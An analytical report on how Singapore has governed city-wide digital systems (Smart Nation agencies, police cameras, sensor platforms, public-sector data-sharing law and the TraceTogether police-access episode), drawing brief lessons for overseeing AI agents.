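# Singapore's record in governing city-wide digital systems, and what it shows about overseeing autonomous AI

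## Singapore's digital government: agencies, powers and terms

Singapore is a city-state in South-East Asia. Since 2014 its government has run a national programme, Smart Nation, to use sensors, cameras, a shared digital identity and, more recently, artificial intelligence in the everyday running of the country. Several of the resulting systems are pervasive, meaning they are built into so much of daily life that people cannot easily avoid them. For example, residents use Singpass, the national login, to file tax returns online. Governments and companies elsewhere are now giving work to AI that acts by itself. Singapore adopted pervasive systems early, so its experience may help the people who must oversee such AI.

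Singapore's long experience with login services and camera networks is weak evidence on how to supervise a machine that plans, because those systems do not choose their own next step. It is better evidence on the problems of any powerful shared system, such as who may grant permission, who checks, where data may travel, and what happens to everyone else when a shared part fails. Singapore has also issued guidance specifically for AI agents, but only in January 2026, and a record of how it works in practice will take time to build up.

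### The country

Singapore had 6.21 million people in June 2026, according to official figures in *Overall Population* (2026). Of these, 3.68 million were citizens, 0.55 million permanent residents and 1.98 million non-residents, mostly foreign workers. SingStat's *Land Area (As At December), Annual* (2026) gives the country's land area as 744.3 square kilometres, so there are more than 8,300 people per square kilometre.

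Singapore has one tier of government. The Commonwealth Local Government Forum (CLGF) found no elected local authorities when it profiled the country in 2017–18. Five community development councils run neighbourhood programmes and some social services that ministries delegate to them, but they cannot raise revenue. Central government is responsible for police, roads, railways and hospitals. A ministry that wants to install equipment across the city therefore does not need a city council's agreement.

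The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959 (Euronews, 2025). In the May 2025 election it won 87 of 97 seats with 65.6 per cent of the vote (International IDEA, *Singapore*, 2025), and the opposition Workers' Party won the other ten. The government can therefore expect to pass the laws it drafts and to still be in office when a ten-year programme ends, unlike most governments that want to imitate it.

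### Smart Nation, 2014 to 2026

Singapore's government adopted computers long before people talked about smart cities. The Centre for Liveable Cities, a government research centre, counts six national IT masterplans from 1980 onwards in its history *Technology and the City* (2018). The early plans computerised the civil service and trained programmers, and later ones extended networks to businesses and homes.

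Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong launched Smart Nation on 24 November 2014. In *Smart Nation Launch*, Lee (2014) described the aim as a nation "where people live meaningful and fulfilled lives, enabled seamlessly by technology". Most of his examples were domestic. He described a phone that turns off a forgotten air-conditioner, a journey planner for buses, and sensors in public-housing flats that alert relatives or neighbours when an old person's routine changes. He complained that government departments were "all variously doing their own thing" and wanted someone to coordinate their work. So he created a Smart Nation Programme Office within the Prime Minister's Office and put a cabinet minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, in charge.

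Lee warned in the same speech that malware in a hospital's IT could kill patients and that an attack on the power system could bring down the grid. Engineers call such a system a single point of failure, because its breakdown, compromise or misuse stops or harms everything that depends on it. The master key to a block of flats is an everyday example, since a thief who copies it can enter every flat without picking a lock.

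In March 2015, Pritam Singh, an opposition member of parliament, asked the government for the new Programme Office's budget and terms of reference (Singh, 2015, *COS 2015 Debate*). The government formed a national cybersecurity agency later that year, and in 2016 it launched a technology agency and reorganised its telecoms and media regulators into a single authority. In 2017 it combined the Programme Office with other policymaking and implementing units to form the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, under a committee of ministers. Lee Hsien Loong, the prime minister, said in 2019 that the programme was "not about flaunting glitzy technology" (Lee, 2019, *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Smart Nation Summit Week*).

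Lee's successor, Lawrence Wong, relaunched the initiative as Smart Nation 2.0 on 1 October 2024. Wong (2024) said in *PM Lawrence Wong at the Launch of Smart Nation 2.0* that the first phase had been about "building up capabilities and encouraging the use of technology". By then, nearly all government services were digital. His three goals for the second phase were growth, community and trust. Trust covered the reliability of digital infrastructure, scams, and help for victims of online abuse. Wong gave security far more attention than it had received in 2014, when it was one aspect among many, and he pointed to recent disruptions abroad that had left hospitals and airports unable to function. By this time, his ministry of digital affairs was describing digital technologies as "an integral and pervasive part of our lives", in a statement quoted by Human Resources Online.

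That ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), now leads the programme, according to MDDI's *The Smart Nation vision*. Smart Nation has thus moved from the prime minister's office to an ordinary ministry. AI, by contrast, has moved closer to the prime minister, with Wong chairing a National AI Council since February 2026. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy*, published in May 2026, lists ten priorities, including making AI a routine part of public-sector work and strengthening governance and testing as the risks grow more complex.

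In his budget speech that February, Wong gave another reason for central direction. He wanted research, regulation and investment promotion to "act in concert and pull in the same direction" (TechNode Global, 2026). This can spare companies from contradictory instructions, but it also requires regulators to work towards the same goals as the officials whose job is to attract the companies being regulated. How much that matters depends on who holds which powers.

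### Which body does what

MDDI sets digital policy in four domains, which its *About Us* page lists as the economy, government, security and society. Agencies under MDDI do much of the practical work, while finance, transport, policing and health have their own authorities.

| Body | Main work |
|---|---|
| Government Technology Agency (GovTech) | Builds digital services for the public sector, helps public bodies run their IT, and regulates their IT purchasing, data protection and cybersecurity |
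| Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Develops and regulates the telecoms and media industries; issues guidance on AI |
| Cyber Security Agency (CSA) | Protects national cyberspace, including essential services |
| Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) | Enforces the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Acts as central bank; licenses and supervises financial firms |
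| Land Transport Authority (LTA) | Plans and regulates roads, public transport and vehicles |
| Ministry of Home Affairs | Oversees the police and the civil defence force |
| Synapxe | Builds and runs IT for public hospitals and clinics |

MDDI lists the first four bodies in the table among its agencies, along with Open Government Products, a small experimental team that writes software for public use.

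GovTech is the clearest case of one organisation building, operating and overseeing digital systems. According to its entry in the Singapore Government Directory, it builds technology, supports agencies in "managing enterprise IT operations", and regulates public-sector data protection and cybersecurity. The permanent secretary for Smart Nation and digital government, a senior civil servant, chairs its board, which also includes outsiders such as a university president and the head of audit at a large bank. But GovTech's chief executive also holds a post inside the ministry, as Government Chief Digital Technology Officer. The minister in charge of the agency, Jasmin Lau, is one of MDDI's ministers of state, as she told GovTech staff in *Opening Speech by Minister of State Jasmin Lau at GovTech Townhall* (Lau, 2026).

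Roles also overlap at the ministry level. MDDI's portfolio in the Singapore Government Directory includes both infocomm regulation and infocomm industry development, as well as public-sector IT and the regulation of data protection. The Home Affairs ministry also has overlapping roles. It built myResponder, an app that calls nearby volunteers to a cardiac arrest or a small fire, and is responsible for the emergency services that the app supports.

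There is a decent argument for this arrangement. People who build systems know their weak points, and a central agency can impose one standard on dozens of public bodies that would otherwise each invent their own. Skilled staff are also scarce in a small country. Lee argued in 2014 that the government could not outsource everything, because it needed its own engineers even to specify what it wanted to buy.

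When a system fails, the official who judges whether its safeguards were good enough may report to the same people who set its deadline and budget. An organisation chart is not evidence that this has ever biased a decision in Singapore, but it does show that an independent check on a GovTech system has to come from outside that reporting line, from Parliament, the courts, the Auditor-General, a specially appointed inquiry or the press.

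### Law, licence conditions and guidance

Official announcements in Singapore tend to describe rules in the same language of safeguards and responsibility, however much legal force they have, so it helps to check what happens to someone who ignores a particular rule.

A statute, such as the Cybersecurity Act, binds everyone within its scope, and courts can punish a breach. Parliament amended the Act in 2024 to cover a wider set of systems because, as Wong explained, the country had come to rely on cloud services and data centres. However, statutes may exclude the state. The American magazine CityLab reported in 2017 that Singapore's data protection law restricted companies and largely excluded the public sector.

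Licence conditions bind a narrower group, the firms that need a regulator's permission to do business. A bank that breaches the conditions MAS attaches to its licence risks a penalty or, at the extreme, losing the licence. Some codes of practice work in a similar way. Singapore's Code of Practice for Online Safety applies to social media services designated by the government, which must protect young users, for instance through more restrictive account settings for children.

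Voluntary guidance, such as IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework and its edition for AI agents, carries no penalty of its own. The press release for the agent edition, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), accurately describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures, although it also refers to measures that organisations "need to put in place". A company breaks no law by ignoring the framework, but it remains answerable under other laws if its agent leaks customers' personal data. Guidance can also become binding if a regulator copies it into licence conditions or a large customer writes it into a contract.

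A regulatory sandbox relaxes binding rules so that a firm can try a new product, within set limits and for a set time, while the regulator watches. For example, a company might be allowed to run delivery robots on the footpaths of one housing estate for six months. The firm must accept the limits to get the exemption, so a sandbox differs from voluntary guidance. Wong promised more sandboxes for AI in his 2026 budget speech.

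### What makes an AI agent different

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. A chatbot asked about dentists returns a list, whereas an agent could read the user's calendar, compare clinics, book a slot and pay the deposit. MDDI gives similarly everyday examples of what can go wrong, such as an agent updating a customer database or making a payment incorrectly or without authority.

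An agent's action-space and autonomy determine how much harm it can do and how soon a person would notice. Its action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. If the dental agent can use the calendar and the booking page but has no access to a payment card, paying the deposit is outside its action-space, even if it concludes that it should pay. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides how to reach a goal without instructions or human approval at each step. A version that proposes an appointment and waits for approval has less autonomy than one that chooses the clinic and time itself, even if both have identical tools.

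An organisation can adjust the two separately, and the 2026 framework recommends limits on both, as well as checkpoints that require human approval. It also notes that these checkpoints are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably. For example, someone who has approved forty sensible bookings will probably read the next one less carefully.

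### The evidence and where it comes from

The public record on these systems consists of statutes, answers in Parliament, reports of official inquiries, government statistics, and a smaller body of independent research and journalism. Statutes set out what an agency may do, but not what it does in practice. Parliamentary answers record a minister's stated position, often in response to a question from an opposition member. Inquiry reports tend to be the most useful on causes because investigators can question staff and examine logs that outsiders never see, but they exist only for serious failures.

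Much of this material comes from the Singapore government, whose record this report examines. One example is the Centre for Liveable Cities' history. Two ministries set up the centre, the minister in charge of Smart Nation wrote a foreword to the history, and the Smart Nation office contributed to it. Its dates and its account of the reorganisations are probably sound, because officials had little reason to misstate them. But its claim of "marked efficiency gains" from "well-planned and coordinated efforts" needs supporting figures from someone with less at stake.

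On 2 March 2026, Minister of State Jasmin Lau conceded to Parliament that citizens still face slow services and forms asking for information the government already has. They also face "systems that do not speak easily to one another" (Lau, 2026, *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*). Lee had set up an office to fix that problem more than eleven years earlier. Lau's statement deserves more weight because it runs against the speaker's interest.

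## Sensors and police cameras in public places

The Smart Nation Sensor Platform is a set of shared services that Singapore's public bodies use to collect and exchange sensor data. Many of its uses are domestic, like the ones Lee described in 2014. According to the government's Smart Nation website, smart water meters help households find leaks, and a pilot at public pools uses computer vision to alert lifeguards to swimmers who may be drowning. By April 2021, more than 5,600 older people in rental flats had a button that calls for help. The police run their own camera network, PolCam, which they launched in 2012. It is far larger than the platform's video service and has a very different history.

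### From a sensor to a decision

If a public agency's camera records someone smoking in a no-smoking area, that agency holds the footage and its staff can watch it. If another agency needs the footage, the owner can share it through GovTech's Cloud Video Exchange. According to GovTech, the owner still controls the camera and decides who may view the footage, while the other agency watches through a web page. The service can also report which user opened which video, and when.

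An agency can then connect the video to analysis software. According to GovTech's *Video Analytics System*, one use is to detect smoking outside permitted areas and alert the National Environment Agency, which decides what to do. GovTech does not state there how often the software wrongly reports smoking, or whether an officer must look at the clip before the agency acts.

Readings from other sensors, such as a water-level gauge, can travel by a different route. According to Computer Weekly, this route consists of a hardware kit that supports more than a hundred sensors, gateway software, and a cloud platform called Decada, which manages the devices and analyses their data. Several agencies share Decada, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and so depends on a foreign company's computers. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether staff at GovTech or Microsoft can read the data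 an agency stores there.

Officials can find and request past sensor readings through the Trusted Centre for Sensor Data, whose software sends each request to whoever has authority to approve it. Agencies used to negotiate each exchange separately, which took six to thirteen months, according to the OECD's *Trusted Centre for Sensor Data (TCS)*, an entry that Singapore's project team appears to have written. In its first two years, the centre served more than 760 users in 37 agencies and met over 170 requests, each within seven working days. Under internal government rules, agencies must now share data unless legislation prevents it.

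That saves a lot of time. It also removes a crude safeguard, since officials who had to argue for half a year to get data had some reason not to request it idly. A record of every request would be a better safeguard, provided someone independent reads it. The government does not appear to publish one, so outsiders cannot tell which agency requested which data.

Agencies were still sharing video only on a small scale in 2025. In March, GovTech counted four agencies and 196 cameras on the Cloud Video Exchange, while its Video Analytics System had ten agencies and 80 monthly users. Most footage therefore probably stays with the agency that recorded it.

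PolCam footage goes to the Police Operations Command Centre. Assistant watch officers there, who are conscripts doing national service, search live pictures for anything suspicious, which the Singapore Police Force's *The Watchful Protectors* calls "virtual patrolling". If something worries them, they alert a watch officer, who can send a patrol. Video analytics speeds up the search for a suspect or a missing person, and investigators can later use recordings as evidence in court. In the police's account, people still decide how to respond to what the cameras pick up. *The Watchful Protectors* does not explain how long the police keep footage in which nothing happened, how many officers can open it, or whether the software matches faces or only things like clothing.

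### Lamppost-as-a-Platform

The most ambitious plan for the sensor platform, which the government called Lamppost-as-a-Platform, involved street lights. In 2017 Peter Ong, then head of the civil service, said the aim was to turn all 110,000 of Singapore's lampposts into a connected network of wireless sensors, as OpenGov Asia reported. Lampposts already have electricity and stand close together, so agencies could share them instead of each putting up its own poles and cables.

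Sensors on the posts might measure rainfall or air quality, count electric scooters, or detect the sound of a car crash. Cameras could also feed facial recognition software, and Reuters reported in April 2018 that this worried security experts and rights groups. GovTech told Reuters that it might use the software to analyse crowds and to help investigators after a terrorist attack. Yitu, a Chinese company that was considering a bid, advertised a system that could identify 1.8 billion faces, more than 300 times Singapore's population at the time, in under three seconds.

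Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, feared that governments could use such technology against political opponents or to deter peaceful protest. Ian Wilson, a security lecturer at Murdoch University in Australia, thought Singapore did not have enough crime or terrorism to justify it. The government answered that it faced threats from local militants and foreign terrorists.

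Tan Kok Yam, a senior Smart Nation official, tried to calm these fears a month later. He told Khan (2018) in *'Smart lampposts' in Singapore won't shine light into people's lives* that the government had "no plans to do moral policing". He also said that officials would need a purpose before they could open personal data, and that the government would be able to trace and penalise anyone who abused their access. Those are real controls if they work, but the government could change its plans without asking anyone. Archan Misra, a professor at Singapore Management University, worried more about hackers, because the posts might communicate over Wi-Fi frequencies that anyone with a laptop can interfere with.

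The trials took place in two built-up areas, Geylang and One-North, and at Punggol Northshore, a new development where planners could allow for sensors from the start. Aravindan reported that ST Engineering, a Singaporean technology and defence group, had won a S$7.5 million contract for the work. The government later said the trials began in late 2017, but in May 2018 officials were still testing prototypes and expected to start in Geylang and One-North the following year.

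In November 2023 a member of parliament, Yip Hon Weng, asked whether the trial had finished and whether a large rollout would follow. Teo (2023), the minister in charge of Smart Nation, replied in *Update on Lamppost as a Platform Project* that a large rollout was not practical. She said agencies could now use mobile sensors and fuel cells, which cost less and were more flexible than equipment fixed to a post.

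The government gave up the lampposts but kept the means of moving data between agencies. Teo mentioned data exchange platforms and "governance models" that allow agencies to share what their sensors collect. One exchange, ADEX, began as the sensor platform's Sensor Data Exchange and now carries other kinds of information too, according to OpenGov Asia.

The government deserves credit for dropping a prominent project and telling Parliament so. Stopping was fairly easy, because the trial covered three sites and no essential service depended on 110,000 converted posts. But the stated reasons were cost and convenience. Teo's answer did not mention facial recognition, so it gave no accuracy figures and no view on whether the critics were right. If mobile sensors had been more expensive, the lamppost project might well have gone ahead. Although the trial settled whether lampposts were good value,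 it left open whether the public should accept cameras on them that recognise faces.

### The growth of PolCam

The police cameras, by contrast, kept spreading. They began in public housing blocks and multi-storey car parks, and in July 2016 the police announced an expansion to town centres and other public areas (Singapore Police Force, 2016). Officials have since published running totals, including in speeches and a parliamentary reply (Ministry of Home Affairs, *PolCam*, 2021; Teo, 2024; *Committee of Supply Debate 2024*; Ministry of Home Affairs, *Data on Government surveillance and enforcement camera deployment*, 2026; AsiaOne, *Public trust in Home Team at 10-year high*, 2026).

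| Date | Cameras | Cases the cameras helped to solve | Date for reaching 200,000 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | More than 90,000 | More than 5,000 | 2030 |
| February 2024 | Fewer than 100,000 | About 7,500 | Mid-2030s |
| September to November 2026 | More than 100,000 | More than 10,000 | Mid-2030s |

The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, gave Parliament the 2030 target in August 2021, according to DT Next's *Singapore to double police cameras to more than 200,000 over next decade*. That target is out of date, as ministers have said "mid-2030s" since at least February 2024. Shanmugam did so again on 13 November 2026, although a sub-heading in AsiaOne's report of that speech still gives 2030.

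Even the later date requires the police to install cameras much faster. They had over 90,000 cameras in October 2021 and passed 100,000 only after February 2024. They now have about nine years to add roughly another 100,000 while replacing old ones.

PolCam often faces political pressure to add cameras, whereas the lampposts had no similar political support. In January 2026 one member of parliament asked whether the police would put cameras around all places of worship (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Security at Places of Worship*, 2026). In May, after a series of burglaries and thefts in Nee Soon South, another asked when streets of private houses there would get them (answered in Ministry of Home Affairs, *Plans for PolCam installations within landed estates in Nee Soon South*, 2026).

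### Whether the cameras reduce crime

Footage clearly helps in particular cases. AsiaOne reported that earlier in 2026 the police used it to identify a man suspected of having a gun, arrested him within eight hours, and later arrested four more people. But the total of 10,000 cases does not show how many the police would have solved without the footage, perhaps more slowly, or how often they searched footage and found nothing.

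Officials also credit the cameras with preventing crime, most often harassment by unlicensed moneylenders, who damage debtors' homes. Teo told Parliament that reports of such damage fell from more than 7,600 in 2012 to fewer than 1,200 in 2023. The ministry's 2021 article claimed that moneylending harassment, in which it included housebreaking and motor vehicle theft, fell by more than half between 2015 and 2020. According to police figures in *Police cameras have helped to solve over 7,500 crimes*, housebreaking in public housing estates fell by 50 per cent between 2015 and 2023.

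These are large falls, but other things besides the cameras could have changed between the two periods. The police may have broken up more lending gangs, or the lenders may have switched from damaging doors to sending threats by phone. 2015 is also an odd starting point for the comparison, because the police had already been installing cameras for three years.

A controlled study would compare places that got cameras with similar places that did not, over the same years. If damage fell by 80 per cent in blocks with cameras and by 70 per cent in blocks without them, most of the fall would have another cause. The police could probably run a similar test from old records by comparing blocks that got cameras early with blocks that got them late. Researchers do not appear to have published such a study of PolCam.

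Researchers have studied camera networks elsewhere, with mixed results. In Medellín, Colombia, *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2020) used a nearly random allocation of cameras and found that both crimes and arrests fell, with no sign that crime had moved to surrounding streets. The cameras probably deterred offenders, since the city had not increased its capacity to monitor the footage and prosecutors could not use it.

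Taipei is a closer match for Singapore. Between July 2009 and December 2011, the city gained nearly 12,000 police-monitored cameras on neighbourhood light poles. Lai and colleagues tested the cameras' effects on property crime and robbery, which CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a guide to policing research, classifies as mixed. British evidence is weaker still. Alexandrie's *Surveillance cameras and crime* cites a study of 13 British camera projects in which recorded crime fell substantially in six, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

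PolCam has probably deterred some crime, but nobody can say how much. The cameras very likely caused only part of the drop of about 84 per cent in damage by moneylenders.

### The missing count of cameras

PolCam is only one of the government's camera networks. On 9 September 2026 Valerie Lee, a member of parliament, asked how many surveillance and enforcement cameras all government agencies were using to detect offences. Shanmugam gave the police figure and said that the government "does not track the number of enforcement cameras" across agencies.

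Lee also asked whether the government had considered joining the networks to save money and reduce street clutter. In a reply published by the Ministry of Home Affairs, Shanmugam said that agencies can already use each other's footage when needed, and that they work together to find chances to share equipment. His example was the lamppost project, which had ended three years earlier. He announced no plan to merge the networks. One advantage of keeping them separate is that an intruder who breaks into one agency's cameras does not also gain access to the others.

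Each agency presumably knows what it owns, but there is no list that covers all of them. GovTech has been trying to build one. Its *Sensor Asset Management (SAM+)* product offers officials "full visibility of all sensors deployed across the Government", displayed on a map. When GovTech last updated that description, in September 2024, the product was still in trials, and two years later the minister had no total to give. GovTech also designed it to help agencies plan and avoid buying duplicate equipment, and its intended users do not include Parliament or the public.

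Most other kinds of oversight depend on such a list. If someone discovers a flaw that lets strangers watch the video from one model of camera, nobody can say without an inventory how many agencies use that model or confirm that all of them have fixed it. An auditor checking how long agencies keep their footage cannot draw a fair sample from an unknown total, and an organisation that loses track of its AI agents would have the same difficulty. *Crime and Video Surveillance*, a research project on the local effects of cameras, names the lack of a systematic registry of installations as one reason police systems are hard to evaluate.

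There is a case for keeping the exact locations of cameras secret, because a public map of them would help burglars plan a route. A yearly table of how many cameras each agency has, what they are for, what software analyses the pictures and how long the agency keeps them would be of very little use to burglars.

### Newer devices that move

Counting is also getting harder because many of the newer devices do not stay in one place. The Traffic Police have a mobile camera that automatically reads number plates and detects offences such as illegal U-turns. In a trial from April 2025 to February 2026, these cameras detected over 67,000 violations, and the police deployed nine of them from March 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Key insights from the Traffic Violation Enforcement Camera trial and implementation plans*. The police are also introducing TRACER, software that searches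 videos sent in by the public for traffic violations and marks when each occurs. A driver's dashboard camera can therefore give the police evidence, though no government register would list it.

Tong (2026) said in *Police Workplan Seminar 2026* that patrol robots already move around Terminal 4 of Changi Airport and that the police will put them in more public spaces. Under the plan Teo gave Parliament in 2024, such robots send live video to police command centres, and officers can talk to passers-by through them.

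Tong, the second minister for home affairs, used the same speech in May 2026 to launch SkyGuardian, a drone that operates from its own box, beyond the sight of any pilot. The police and the ministry's technology agency, HTX, have deployed eight sets in places that fixed cameras cover poorly, such as the industrial area of Tuas and the southern islands. For now the drones patrol routes that the police plan in advance, and an operator can fly one remotely to an incident near its route. Because people choose its routes and send it to incidents, SkyGuardian has less autonomy than the word "autonomous" in official descriptions might suggest. It can take more kinds of action than a fixed camera, though, because it can travel, light up a scene and broadcast warnings to a crowd.

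GovTech and JTC, the state's industrial developer, built the Open Digital Platform to bring a district's smart-city systems together, according to GovTech's *Sensor Platforms and Internet of Things*. Punggol's digital district uses it. Shanmugam expects humanoid robots to come next, for dangerous work such as handling hazardous materials. In April 2026 he warned that the ministry must assume attackers will target these systems, according to The Star's *Singapore Home Team to develop space satellite, humanoid robots, more AI* (2026). He hoped hackers at a convention in Singapore would help find weaknesses before officers rely on the equipment.

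The police can also use sensors installed for other purposes. From 1 January 2027, every Singapore-registered vehicle on the road must carry a unit that uses satellites to work out road charges. Loi (2026) reported in *From January 2027, data from ERP 2 on-board units can be used* that the government also expects to use the data to prevent and solve crimes. The Land Transport Authority anonymises the data it uses for traffic planning, but it can retrieve a particular vehicle's location when it needs to enforce the law.

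## Limits on the state's use of the data it collects

Many data protection laws include purpose limitation, the rule that whoever collects data for one stated purpose needs fresh authority to use it for another. The rule would restrict, for example, police use of location data collected by a road-charging unit. In Singapore, the strength of the rule depends on who holds the data. A private clinic and a ministry with identical lists of patients are subject to different laws and overseen by different investigators, and the police can obtain the list from either.

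### Companies, agencies and the police

The Personal Data Protection Act governs the handling of personal data "by organisations", according to its long title (Singapore Statutes Online, *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*). In practice these are mostly companies and charities, because public agencies are exempt. If a shop leaks its customers' details, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) investigates. It can fine the shop, give it directions or accept a voluntary undertaking, according to PDPC's *Singapore's Data Breach Landscape 2023/24* (2025). Fines can reach 10 per cent of annual turnover, according to Kenneth Tiong, a Workers' Party member of parliament (*Speech by Kenneth Tiong on the Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill*, 2026). A customer who suffers a loss can also sue the shop under the Act.

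The Public Sector (Governance) Act, which took effect in 2018, covers public agencies and works mainly through ministers' directions. The *Public Sector (Governance) Bill* (2017), the text that the government put before Parliament, lets a minister direct agencies to follow a government policy on sharing data if the direction serves at least one of seven listed purposes. Agencies must comply. Their officers may share the data despite any common-law duty of confidence, but not where a contract or legal privilege forbids it. The direction can be a circular, and it "does not have legislative effect".

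The bill also bars ministers from issuing directions that contradict a written law, impede a function that a statute makes independent, or require a particular result for a particular person. For example, a minister could direct agencies to share household incomes so that poorer families receive a benefit automatically, but could not use the same power to deny the benefit to a named family.

The seven purposes are broad. One is "to secure economies or efficiencies for the Singapore public sector", which would cover most reasons an agency might have for wanting more data. An agency has to show that a new use serves one of these purposes, but not that it matches people's original reason for providing the data.

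In 2023, the education ministry wanted to survey parents using contact details it had collected during school admissions. The Act did not explicitly cover an agency's new uses of its own data, so the ministry spent an extra month checking whether it could go ahead, as Lau (2026) told Parliament in *Opening Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau, For Second Reading*. An amendment that Parliament passed in January 2026 explicitly allows such reuse. Few parents would object to a survey about schools, but the amendment also covers reuses they might mind more.

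If an agency leaks data, members of the public report it to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which investigates. The Personal Data Protection Commission's reporting service is for incidents at non-government bodies, according to MDDI's *FAQs on reporting data incidents*. An officer who knowingly or recklessly discloses data without authority faces a fine of up to S$5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The same maximum penalties apply to officers who re-identify people in anonymised data without authority, or who use government information for their own gain. These offences apply to individuals, so the agency pays no fine. The bill's data-sharing provisions also give the person affected no right to compensation.

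The government reserves prosecution for the worst cases and otherwise relies on disciplinary action and internal instruction manuals, which require measures such as encryption, according to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill allowing public sector agencies to share data* (2026). In December 2024 the companies registry let anyone look up people's full NRIC numbers, the unique numbers on residents' identity cards. A senior minister said the officers and managers involved would face consequences such as counselling, retraining, and lower performance grades and bonuses, according to The Online Citizen's *Jasmin Lau* (2026).

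Internal rules also govern how agencies use data in AI systems. In its reply to a parliamentary question, *MDDI's response to PQ on strengthen rules*, the ministry says it requires technical and contractual safeguards based on the data's sensitivity and reviews those safeguards regularly. An agency that gave an AI agent access to tax records would therefore answer first to officials elsewhere in the government.

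The police can separately obtain "any data" for a criminal investigation under the Criminal Procedure Code, as Desmond Tan, then a minister of state for home affairs, explained in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021). An officer ranked sergeant or above can order whoever holds the data to produce it. The officer does not need a judge's approval first, so a court may see the data only if prosecutors later use it as evidence.

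### The TraceTogether promise

TraceTogether was Singapore's contact-tracing system for Covid-19. A phone app or small token recorded which other users had been nearby, so that contact tracers could find people an infected person might have exposed. In 2020 the government assured the public that the data was "purely for contact tracing, period", an assurance Tiong later quoted to Parliament.

Christopher de Souza, a member of parliament, asked the home affairs ministry whether the police could use the data in criminal investigations. On 4 January 2021 Tan replied that they could, under the Criminal Procedure Code. He listed safeguards, including secure storage and limits on which officers had access, but did not mention the earlier promise.

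The next day two ministers told Parliament that the police would use the data only for serious offences. On 8 January the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) acknowledged "our error in not stating" that the Code applied to TraceTogether. It did not call the police access a mistake, and argued that denying the police the data completely would be against the public interest.

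The office also promised a law restricting police use of the data to seven categories of offence. Two ministers met journalists, lawyers, technology experts and academics the same day to hear their views. The categories were already attached to the announcement, so the people at the meeting probably had little influence on them.

Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Smart Nation, had given an assurance about TraceTogether, but a minister's assurance does not change a statute. The Code covered all data by default, including kinds that did not exist when Parliament passed it. The police could therefore demand TraceTogether records from the day the system started, whatever its makers intended, without any official deciding to break the assurance. According to Tiong, Balakrishnan acknowledged that he had been "blindsided" because he had not considered existing law when he gave it.

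Balakrishnan could not have fixed this with a direction under the Public Sector (Governance) Act either, because a direction cannot contradict a written law. To make the promise binding, the government needed Parliament to change the law before people started using the app.

A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent. Suppose it tells the agent to use customer records only for refunds, but gives it a login that opens the whole database. The agent can then do much more than handling refunds requires, and the company will not notice unless someone checks what the login allows.

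### The law of February 2021

The government introduced its bill on 1 February under an urgent procedure that allows all three readings in one sitting. Tan closed the debate the following day, less than a month after the disclosure. The police could now use the data only for these categories of offence, which the government listed in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal* (2021):

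- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing a life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, where there is reason to believe the person will cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape

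The restrictions apply regardless of any other written law. That wording matters more than the list because it blocks every general power to obtain data, including powers the drafters did not anticipate. If the law had only amended the Criminal Procedure Code, the same problem could have arisen under another statute with a similar power.

The government also tightened the procedure for requests. Tan (2021) told Parliament in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that only an officer of inspector rank or above could ask for the data, and that the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve each request. The agencies that held the data had to refuse requests for other offences. Tan also promised logs of which officers had opened the data. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, four times the maximum under the Public Sector (Governance) Act, or up to two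 years in prison.

These checks are stricter than those the police face for most other data, but they all operate within the government until a case reaches trial. Tan did not propose that a judge approve requests or that anyone outside the government inspect the logs.

Several members asked Tan to let the police also use the data to investigate molestation and offences against vulnerable people. He agreed that it would help solve such crimes but refused because the government had to weigh public safety against public health, which he called "a very tough balancing act". The request shows why purpose limitation is hard to maintain. People usually have a good reason for proposing a new use, and whoever refuses has to explain why some victims won't get this help.

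Tan also told Parliament that the police had asked for TraceTogether data only once, for a murder in May 2020. The suspect had not installed the app, so the police got nothing useful. In April 2022 Leon Perera, another member, asked how many investigations had used the data. Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, answered that there had still been only one request and that no investigation had used the data since.

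By then the police had gained no useful evidence from the access that caused the dispute. A rare terrorist attack might still have justified that access, as Tan argued. But on the record up to April 2022, the government would have lost nothing by promising in 2020 to exclude the police altogether.

The government also promised to stop using the system once the pandemic ended and to delete the personal data "as soon as practicable". Its explanation of the bill did not set a deadline or name anyone outside the government to confirm the deletion. It allowed researchers to keep using anonymised data to study epidemics.

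### Uptake and trust

By 1 February 2021 more than 80 per cent of the population had downloaded the TraceTogether app or collected a token. The government said that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. This is why officials worried about losing users, but the figures are of little help in judging how people reacted to the disclosure.

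The 80 per cent is a running total. It includes everyone who downloaded the app in 2020, before they knew the police could obtain its data, and it does not fall when someone deletes the app or stops carrying the token. Measuring the reaction would require comparing daily active users before and after 4 January, and the government does not appear to have published such a comparison.

Five years later, in January 2026, Tiong told Parliament that the backlash had been significant because people "felt misled about how their data would be used". Lau disagreed in *Closing Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau, For Second Reading* (2026), saying that Singaporeans had understood the explanation and continued to use TraceTogether, though neither she nor Tiong gave any figures.

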